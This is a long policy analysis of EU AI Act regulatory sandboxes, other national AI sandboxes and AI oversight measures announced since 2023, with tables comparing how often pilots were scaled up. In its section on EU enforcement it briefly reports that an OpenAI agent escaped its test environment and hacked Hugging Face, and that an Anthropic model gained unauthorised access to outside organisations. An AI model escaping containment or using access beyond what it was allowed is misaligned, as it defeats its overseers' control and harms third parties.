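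Article 57 requires each country to give such companies a supervised place to test. The amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets out the steps. Suppose a start-up has written software that ranks CVs. The start-up and the national authority first agree on a plan for the test, with a time limit and safeguards. The authority then explains what the Act requires and helps the start-up look for problems, such as whether the software marks down women. At the end, the authority writes an exit report. The bodies that later check the software must take this report "positively into account" and use it to speed up their assessment "to a reasonable extent".

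If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority can fine it for breaking the AI Act. If the data protection regulator also supervised the test and gave guidance, the start-up is also safe from fines under data protection law. But it remains liable for any damage the test causes, so an applicant harmed by the software could still sue. The authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the start-up cannot reduce.

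The AI Act's sandboxes offer firms less relief than some financial regulators have. The FCA can waive its own rules for a test, and the CFPB's 2019 sandbox shielded firms from liability, whereas the AI Act's requirements mostly stay in force. The main exception concerns personal data. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), participants may process this data for projects in the public interest if they need it, keep it secure and delete it afterwards.

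Leaving the sandbox also does not count as approval. Under the European Commission's detailed rules of 10 November 2026, a firm gets no presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will not assume its product complies. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the reasoning behind these rules. Small firms should take part free of charge unless their test involves exceptional costs, and authorities may charge larger firms the actual cost of the service.

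### One country out of 27

*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) uses public documents to group EU member states by how far they had got in setting up AI sandboxes by June 2025.

| Stage in June 2025 | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Spain | 1 |
| Actively preparing | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | 5 |
| Intentions declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands | 4 |
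| No detailed public plans | Sixteen countries, including France, Germany and Italy | 16 |

The numbers add up to 26 because the list leaves out Greece. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, still used this count in March 2026, though it dates the findings to August 2025.

Two months later, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still reported that one of the 27 countries, or about 4%, had a working sandbox in May 2026. If this was a new count, none of the five countries that were actively preparing sandboxes had opened one in the 11 months since Ahern's survey. But it may just have repeated the older figure. Finland, for instance, had expected its sandbox rules to be in force by February.

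Nobody appears to have published a newer total, so the number operating in late 2026 is uncertain. Article 57 requires the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, to keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should eventually make them easier to count.

Until then, a forecaster who counts any scheme that advises on AI will get a higher number than one who counts only sandboxes set up under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025, while Ahern put Denmark among the countries with no detailed plans. According to Cullen International (2024), the Danish scheme comes from the data protection authority and advises organisations on applying data protection law to AI. This probably explains the disagreement. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), an overview by an association of privacy professionals, said that many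 member states had already set up their sandboxes.

Germany has prepared for an AI sandbox without opening one. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, began simulating a sandbox in May 2025 with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* says the final report came out in March 2026 and is meant to guide a real sandbox later. Germany is therefore further along than the description "no detailed public plans" suggests, but a simulation would not have met the legal duty under the original deadline.

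### Why the deadline moved

On 29 June 2026, the EU's Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval to an amendment to the law, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Without the amendment, as many as 26 countries would have been in breach.

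The Commission shares the blame with the governments. It had to issue common rules on how to run the sandboxes, but published a draft only in December 2025 and the final version in November 2026. A country that met the original deadline would have opened its sandbox three months before the final version was published. Marcelin notes that governments had to design their schemes and recruit and train staff without this guidance.

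Some countries may also have lacked anyone to run a sandbox. The November rules encourage pilot projects in countries that have not yet formally named their authorities under the Act, which suggests that some had still not done so.

The new deadline for opening sandboxes is 2 August 2027. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit apply from 2 December 2027. A company that enters a sandbox on the day of the deadline will have four months before those rules apply to it. An FCA test usually lasts about six months, so a test of similar length would end about two months after the rules take effect. Companies that put AI into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

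The Act has always let countries meet their obligation by joining another country's sandbox, as long as their own companies get equivalent coverage. This could help small countries that would struggle to staff their own. It could also make the count of national sandboxes misleading, because five countries sharing one sandbox would all comply but add only one to the total.

The law now allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open its own sandbox for AI systems built by the same company that made the underlying general-purpose model. A chatbot from a large AI laboratory would be a typical example.

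### Spain's twelve systems

Spain developed the idea of a pilot sandbox with the Commission in 2022. Its new AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a built-in sandbox, in which the data protection and medicines agencies also take part. The first call for applications ran from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025. Spain received 44 applications, chose 12 and opened the sandbox for testing on 3 April 2025.

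Ahern reports that officials wanted a varied group so that they could learn about as many sectors as possible. The 12 systems included:

- a tool for assessing credit risk and another that transcribes emergency calls
- digital age verification and facial recognition
- software that checks job candidates against a vacancy, and a service that matches freelancers with projects
- an early warning system for incidents in crowds, and one that protects data flows in electricity distribution.

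The others were for machinery and healthcare, among them an automated telephone system that monitors patients.

This variety leaves officials with only one or two systems in each area. They can find out which parts of the Act confuse developers, but cannot easily tell whether a problem with one facial recognition product is common to all such products. The FCA's stablecoin tests instead put several similar products through at once.

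In December 2025, eight months after testing began, AESIA used the early experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. These may matter more than the tests, because they are available to every company, not only the 12 in the sandbox. They also fit the OECD's observation that sandboxes change guidance and advice more often than rules. It is not clear how many of the 12 systems have reached the market, or whether a second round has followed.

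The outcome of the Spanish sandbox is not yet known. The royal decree that created it in November 2023 set a maximum life of 36 months, so Spain needs a longer-lasting legal basis to keep a sandbox open under Article 57. A scheme's age is also easy to overstate. IAPP dates the Spanish pilot from 2022, which would make it about four years old in late 2026, but companies could not begin testing until April 2025.

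### Whether companies will want a place

Even where the law requires a government to open a sandbox, companies can choose not to use it. Ahern doubts that they will find it attractive, mainly because it relaxes the rules so little and gives them no certificate at the end.

A company can comply without joining a sandbox. If it follows a harmonised standard (an official technical standard), regulators will presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. A large company can also pay for legal advice, test its product itself or use a private testing service, all without showing the unfinished product to a regulator. For simple questions, a help desk is quicker than a sandbox. Many applicants may turn out not to need a sandbox test, as in Singapore's financial sandbox.

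The standards are a weak alternative to sandboxes because most don't exist yet. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the Parliament's research service reports that they published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Small companies may therefore find a sandbox most useful in the next year or two, but most countries have yet to open one.

Companies also worry about confidentiality. A company may have to show its algorithms and business plans to officials who also deal with its competitors, and a regulator that looks closely may find faults the company would rather fix in private. Spain tried to reassure applicants by promising permanent confidentiality. Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) lists companies' concerns as including confidentiality, liability, slow reviews and what happens to a product after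 the sandbox ends.

The Spanish figures are mildly encouraging. Spain easily filled its first round, with 44 applications for 12 places, and accepted 27% of applicants, not far below the 33% the FCA accepted during its cohort years. But Spain opened first, and curiosity may account for some of the demand. If all 27 countries open sandboxes, they will also compete for many of the same companies.

Ahern warns that this competition could draw companies to whichever country's sandbox has a reputation for being lenient, so that the Act would in practice mean different things in different places. To address this, the November 2026 rules require common selection criteria and templates, and are meant to lead every country to recognise the results. Standard forms should help, though they cannot stop officials in two countries from giving different advice on the same product.

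Not everyone in industry sees the lack of relaxed rules as a defect. In *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita*, Hidalgo (2026), head of AI at the Spanish trade association Adigital, describes the purpose of a sandbox as better support from regulators and wants Europe to treat the network as permanent infrastructure. On this view, Article 57 sets up an advice service with a testing facility more than an experiment. If so, uptake and the quality of the advice are better measures of its success than the number of rules that change.

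### A recommendation that does not bind

On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in areas that EU law does not yet cover. In its press release, carried in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), the Commission presents the proposal as a response to differing rules and uncertainty across Europe. The AI Act already has its own sandbox rules, so the proposal appears to target other fields.

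The member states agreed on the text on 4 December 2026. Under it, they should set clear conditions for entry, liability, intellectual property and the route to market after a test, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). They should also have a procedure for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm. Unlike most sandboxes under the AI Act, these could exempt participants from specific legal requirements.

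The text is a non-binding recommendation that "invites" governments to apply it as soon as possible, with no fixed date. The Council's 2020 conclusions were also non-binding, and six years later they had not led to a common approach. Even Article 57, which set a binding duty and a deadline, did not produce sandboxes on time.

In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) accepts that the proposed recommendation looks modest but considers it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. National regulators would try out lighter rules, compare results and gradually build a shared approach. That could happen, especially as the recommendation encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. But regulators who want to open a sandbox could mostly have done so already, and the recommendation gives reluctant regulators no new reason to open one.

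### Norway and Britain

Norway's is the clearest case of an AI sandbox that has lasted. The data protection authority launched it in 2020 as part of the national AI strategy. The authority chooses a few projects and works through privacy questions with them. In return, participants agree to be fully open about the authority's assessments, so that others can learn from the examples. The Datasphere Initiative's *How Sandboxes Drive Innovation and Smarter Regulation* reports that the authority later made the scheme permanent.

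The Norwegian sandbox counts as scaled. It is probably also a durable regime, since it outlasted the 2021 change of government and the authority still had a sandbox coordinator in 2026. Its task was easier than that of most sandboxes because the authority was explaining a law that already applied to everyone. It therefore needed no new powers and could continue whether or not any rule changed.

It publishes every assessment, whereas under the AI Act an authority can publish an exit report only if the company agrees. Full publication probably discourages some companies, but it lets a handful of projects help many others. A European sandbox that admits 12 companies and keeps their reports private will have to rely on general guidance, as Spain did, to help other companies.

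Britain has one scheme of each kind. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, began its AI Airlock in 2024 to work out what evidence the makers of AI medical devices should provide, and chose five products for the first round. The scheme helps companies and the regulator understand the existing rules, and taking part is not approval. The Airlock is unfinished. It still had a delivery lead in April 2026, who contributed to the Datasphere Initiative's study.

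The AI Growth Lab, which the British government proposed in October 2025, would go further by letting companies test AI products in fields such as healthcare and transport with particular regulations temporarily suspended or modified. The government began by asking for evidence on how to design it and who should run it. Relaxing any rules set by Parliament would require a legal power, which the Airlock did not need.

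### Utah, Texas and the SANDBOX Act

American schemes focus more on relaxing rules. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created a state AI office that can sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement with a company. The agreement can give the company time to fix a breach before it faces a penalty, and can reduce any fine. Each agreement lasts up to a year and can be extended once.

One of the first agreements was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers. In 2025 Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots, the subject that the office had chosen to study first. This is one of the quickest links between an AI sandbox and a new rule, but ElizaChat's agreement was only a few months old, so the law must have been based more on the office's wider research than on results from the test. The legislature also moved the programme's end date from May 2025 to July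 2027. Because it still has an end date, the programme counts as unfinished, like the paediatric drug vouchers.

Texas followed with a law that took effect in January 2026. Companies can apply to test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or approvals they would otherwise need, and the state will not punish them for breaking rules it has waived. IAPP's 2025 overview listed the Texas sandbox as authorised but not yet set up, Delaware's as approved, and Oklahoma's and Pennsylvania's as proposals.

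Like Arizona's financial sandbox, the state schemes cannot waive federal law. To address this, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let a company ask the White House science office for relief from federal regulations that hinder an AI product. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times.

A waiver could therefore last for ten years, much longer than a typical test. By then a company would have customers and staff who depended on it, as the Canadian cryptocurrency platforms did. An exemption that long looks more like a way of removing a rule for selected companies than a test of it, though supporters could reply that short trials discourage investment.

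| Scheme | Started | Early users | Main benefit to a company | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's data protection sandbox | 2020 | A few selected projects | Guidance | Permanent |
| Spain's AI sandbox | April 2025 | 12 of 44 applicants | Guidance and no fines under the AI Act | Pilot with a limited life |
| British AI Airlock | 2024 | Five products | Guidance | Staffed in April 2026 |
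| British AI Growth Lab | Not at the time of the proposal | None | Relaxed rules | Proposed in October 2025 |
| Utah's AI programme | 2024 | ElizaChat among the first | Time to fix breaches and lower fines | Extended in 2025 to July 2027 |
| Texas's AI sandbox | Law in force from January 2026 | None in 2025 | Waived state rules | Authorised |
| US SANDBOX Act | Not at the time of the bill | None | Waived federal rules | Introduced in September 2025 |

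Norway's sandbox, the only permanent scheme in the table, offers guidance and does not relax any rules. One case cannot establish a pattern, and this sandbox is also the oldest, which may explain why it has lasted. But guidance may be easier to make permanent, because a regulator can usually offer advice under powers it already has, while a government may need a new statute to waive rules. A guidance sandbox is a poor test of whether a rule should change, because every participant has to follow the existing rule.

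Worldwide totals combine both kinds. The Datasphere Initiative counted 31 AI sandboxes in 2025 and 90 across 39 countries in 2026. Some of the added sandboxes are new, but the 2026 count also draws on a larger database. It includes general sandboxes that admit AI, such as Japan's, and schemes that provide data or computing power but involve no regulation. The increase therefore does not show that the use of sandboxes to regulate AI tripled.

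## AI governance mechanisms announced since 2023

AI sandboxes admit a few companies at a time. The best-known measures announced since 2023 focused instead on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and included pledges, an executive order, new testing institutes and eventually laws.

To avoid favouring mechanisms that survived, the list below includes every prominent announcement from July 2023 to May 2024 in which the US or British government, alone or as host of a summit, introduced a new way to oversee the developers of these models. The five that qualify are the White House commitments, President Biden's executive order, the British and American AI safety institutes, and the commitments that companies made in Seoul. The list excludes the G7's code of conduct, which Japan led, and joint declarations in which governments asked nothing of companies.

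The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's AI safety law were added to the list because they gained legal force, so including them in a survival rate would inflate it.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The promises had no legal basis, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

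In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its AI systems. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that each company met each indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

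The average score was 53% and the median 50%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September signatories. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories hardly build models of their own.

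Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the individual scores it describes.)

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Other scores are too high. The average for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, largely because companies that made no such products received the points automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84%. The study also can't show how much of this the companies would have done anyway.

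President Trump never cancelled the commitments, but without a monitor or a deadline there was little to cancel. They count as stalled.

### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks related to AI. Its main requirement for companies was that any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations report this to the Commerce Department and share its safety test results. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports regular, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

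The order lasted less than 15 months. Like the Biden order behind the Medicare drug pilots, it was revoked with one signature, but agencies had already acted on much of it. A pilot the order had started, which gives academic researchers access to computing power, continued under the new administration.

The rules for the government's own use of AI also largely survived. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems and apply safeguards to the riskiest ones. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with its own, which kept modified versions of all three requirements. The developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department ended without a replacement.

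Presidents of both parties have continued to rely on executive orders, which are fragile, to govern AI. By October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) had proposed ways to strengthen a newer one, Executive Order 14409.

### Whether agencies carry out their orders

An order can also fail while it is still in force. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two executive orders on AI from President Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They searched public records for evidence that the government had met 45 requirements in these documents. For fewer than 40% of the requirements, they could verify that they had been met.

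Some agencies may have acted without leaving a public trace, but several of the requirements were to publish information, such as an inventory of the AI systems an agency used. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in federal grants, notes that nearly half of agencies left known uses of machine learning out of their inventories.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full count. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a paper on how AI policy reaches the public, still cited the 40% figure in November 2026. It also reports that only nine of 407 AI-related federal funding notices (about 2%) contained explicit safeguards. This share measures how far AI policy had spread into grants, not whether agencies had obeyed specific instructions.

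A later audit by the Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had produced an inventory, but only five of the 20 inventories were complete. A second audit, in September 2024, checked 13 management and staffing requirements of the Biden order that had fallen due by March of that year, and found that the government had met all 13. Most of these required a few central offices to issue guidance or set up working groups by a fixed date, which is much easier than getting a hundred agencies to describe their software accurately. A forecaster should therefore expect a central office to publish its guidance, but be far less confident that every agency will follow it.

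### Two institutes and their five names

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute is part of the science ministry and has no statute of its own, so it depends on companies to let it test their models. It built and released testing software that other researchers use, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

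In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute outlasted the change of governing party in July 2024 and is still testing models in late 2026. It has no end date, so it meets the test for a durable regime, even though a minister could close it without Parliament's approval. The government said in 2024 that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

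The US Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in the same week that Sunak announced the UK's, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden order did not mention the institute by name, so revoking the order did not close it. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and also tasked it with guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

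Its core work with companies has grown through these changes of name. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models. In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older agreements were still in force and had been renegotiated to reflect the new administration's priorities. In October the company Scale published a test of the risks AI models pose in chemistry, the first product of its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

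Other signs are worse. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes the center as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

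Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how much testing takes place or what the centre finds. The centre narrowly passes the test for a durable regime. It has no end date, has current agreements with five developers and has survived a change of president, but it still has no statute. A bill to give it one cleared the House science committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

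Name changes can also make forecasting questions ambiguous. A 2024 question about whether the "US AI Safety Institute" would exist at the end of 2026 would resolve to no if read literally. Under the rule Lewis used for US agencies, however, a body that has only been renamed counts as surviving.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories came from more countries than the White House group did and included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

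The central promise was more specific than most made to the White House. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to state what level of risk would be intolerable, how it would test for that risk, and what it would do if a model reached that level. For example, a company might decide not to release a model able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon until it had working safeguards. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't reduce the risk enough.

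Like the White House commitments, the Seoul summit commitments had no legal force, but anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) with one in 2025. Three of the 12, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had a framework before the summit, so at most nine companies acted because of it.

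A company that publishes a framework can still write vague thresholds, or revise them when a model comes close to reaching them, and the Seoul text created no body that could object.

No government has formally ended the Seoul commitments, but laws now cover their main promise. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice also calls for one. The commitments are therefore closest to "absorbed".

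### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

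These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, companies could sign a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

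The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed the sandboxes and the high-risk rules did not delay these powers, perhaps because the Commission could use them without waiting for 27 governments. The Commission can now demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

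Press reports differ on the size of the enforcement team because they count different units. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts only the unit that evaluates models. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. These two teams share the work, so about 70 people is a fairer figure. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would increase the two teams by about half if the EU's 2027 budget funds them.

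The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents model providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

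The first real test of the rules came from two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's questions included how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

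In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So after four months of enforcement, the EU had asked many questions but had opened no formal case and fined nobody.

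A case could also fail because the AI Act exempts research, which lawyers told reporters puts incidents during testing outside the law. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested it could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, the rules would still cover models on the market but little of what happens before release, when both incidents occurred.

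Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". The six months end in February 2027. The rules count as scaled because they have no end date and apply to every provider they were meant to cover. They are not yet a durable regime because they have not been through a change of leadership at the Commission, whose term runs until 2029.

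### California's second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

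Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, so it could miss a smaller but more dangerous model. He asked a group of academics to propose a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above that threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation.

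SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, compulsory audits or new liability for disasters. Supporters of SB 1047 could reasonably say that SB 53 left out the provisions that would have cost companies most. Still, the veto of SB 1047 did not prevent a state law on the same subject from taking effect 15 months later, in January 2026.

California's law operates at scale but is not yet durable. One threat is the change of governor in January 2027, since Newsom cannot serve a third term. Another is the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

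### What outlived the original

| Mechanism | Legal basis | What it delivered | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | None | Evidence for 53% of the indicators, on average | Stalled |
| Executive order of 2023 | Presidential order | Rules for agencies, short-lived reporting by developers | Withdrawn, with parts absorbed |
| British institute | Ministerial decision | Model tests and testing software | Durable |
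| US institute | Commerce Department decision | Testing agreements with five developers | Durable, but weakened |
| Seoul commitments | None | Safety policies from 12 of 20 companies | Absorbed |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU law | Information requests to more than 30 companies | Scaled, not yet durable |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Safety frameworks that developers must publish | Scaled, not yet durable |

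Two of the five announcements on the original list became durable regimes. Five cases are too few to estimate a base rate. The two that lasted are both organisations with staff and a budget, which may be easier to rename than to close.

Several of these instruments ended or faded while their content continued elsewhere. The clearest example is the inventory of government AI systems, which President Trump ordered in 2020 and Congress put into law in 2022. President Biden's memo and the memo that replaced it both kept the inventory. The statute probably helped, because the new administration could not have dropped the inventories by changing a memo.

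SB 1047 is also good evidence, provided one counts only the safety plan and the computing threshold, which survived the veto.

The Seoul commitments give weaker support. Safety frameworks did become a legal duty, but the leading companies were writing them before the summit, and lawmakers could have taken the idea directly from the companies. The White House commitments add one small example of a practice that has spread even though the pledge has been forgotten. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic met Wang and colleagues' standard for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US institute. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed such agreements.

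"Content" is a loose term, since almost any discontinued policy resembles a later one in some respect. A stricter test is whether the same people still owe the same duty. Developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department fails this test. California's emergency office now receives some similar information, but it is no substitute for a federal department with access to classified intelligence.

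The institutes have survived as organisations but lost part of their work. The British government dropped bias as a focus when it renamed its institute. The American centre has kept its testing agreements but stopped publishing its research. A count of surviving organisations would therefore include the centre as a success, even though the public can no longer check its work.

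## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the two largest counts, about 6% of Medicare's payment pilots and about 54% of China's finished policy experiments were scaled up. In the table, "still open" means the outcome was unknown at the time of the count. It excludes schemes that have become permanent.

| Cases | Number | Unit counted | Share scaled | Still open | Main reason for the outcome |
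|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 70 | Payment pilots | 6% | 34% | Few pilots saved money, and the test for expansion was strict |
| FDA | 4 | Pathways and pilots | 25% | 25% | Legal basis, and whether companies had a lasting stake |
| Financial sandboxes worldwide | 28 | Regulators in a 2019 survey | Half reported changing a rule | Unknown | Most tests concerned one firm's product |
| US sandboxes | 18 | Sandboxes | Unknown, but 28% had ever had a user | Unknown | An ordinary licence was often the simpler route |
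| SEC | 5 | Trading pilots | 60% | 0% | The SEC mostly followed the results, and a court blocked one pilot |
| Energy | 3 | Experimental schemes | 33% | 33% | Dutch groups gained little, while British firms wanted advice |
| China | 633 | Policy experiments | 45%, or about 54% of finished ones | 16% | A ministry can adopt a policy by issuing a document |
| EU AI sandboxes | 27 | Countries that must open one | 0%, with 4% running in May 2026 | All | Late guidance and slow preparation |
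| Other AI sandboxes | 6 | Schemes and proposals | 17% | 83% | Most are recent, and Norway's needed no new powers |
| AI oversight announced in 2023 and 2024 | 5 | American and British measures | 40% | 0% | Institutes had staff, while pledges and an order were easy to drop |

The FDA, SEC and energy schemes are selected examples, so their percentages describe only those schemes.

### Why an average would mislead

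A combined rate for Medicare and China depends on how the two are weighted and describes neither government's practice. When every scheme in both counts is included, weighting the two systems equally gives 25%. Pooling all 703 schemes gives 41%, because nine in ten of them are Chinese.

Part of the gap between Medicare and China arises because the 6% for Medicare includes pilots that were still running, while the 54% for China excludes them. Among finished Medicare pilots the rate is 9 to 11%, which makes China's rate five or six times as high rather than nine times.

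The sources also count pilots differently. GAO lists four versions of one bundled payment scheme as four separate pilots. Wang and Yang would have counted them as one, because they group related trials with similar aims even when the names and contents change. They might also have merged Pioneer, which CMS expanded, with three other finished pilots for accountable care organisations. Both mergers together would reduce the 46 finished pilots to 40 and raise the rate from 8.7% to 10%, so grouping explains little of the gap.

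The test for success and the political system probably explain much more of the difference between cases. Medicare's actuary wants a 90 to 95% likelihood of savings before certifying a pilot, whereas in China the main requirement is that a ministry is willing to go ahead. The survey of financial regulators used an even looser test, counting any rule change that a regulator linked to its sandbox or a similar initiative.

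### Seven possible predictors

A lack of legal authority is a better predictor of failure than a statute is of success. Doubts about authority weakened the FDA's precertification pilot and ended the SEC's fee pilot. But most EU countries were not ready to open an AI sandbox even though the law required it, and Nevada's sandbox law produced no approvals. The British financial sandbox and the two AI safety institutes have lasted without new laws of their own.

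A statute can also keep a pilot going without making it permanent. Congress required Medicare to test higher payments for small rural hospitals, and GAO lists that pilot as running from 2004 to 2028. Twenty hospitals were taking part in early 2025.

Dedicated funding led to few expansions. The Innovation Center still had $8 billion uncommitted at the end of fiscal year 2024. It had committed $390 million to the Comprehensive Primary Care Initiative, which CMS did not expand, and $79 million to the joint replacement pilot, which CMS did expand. Money may matter more for organisations than for pilots, since the AI safety institutes had budgets and survived, while the White House commitments had no budget and stalled.

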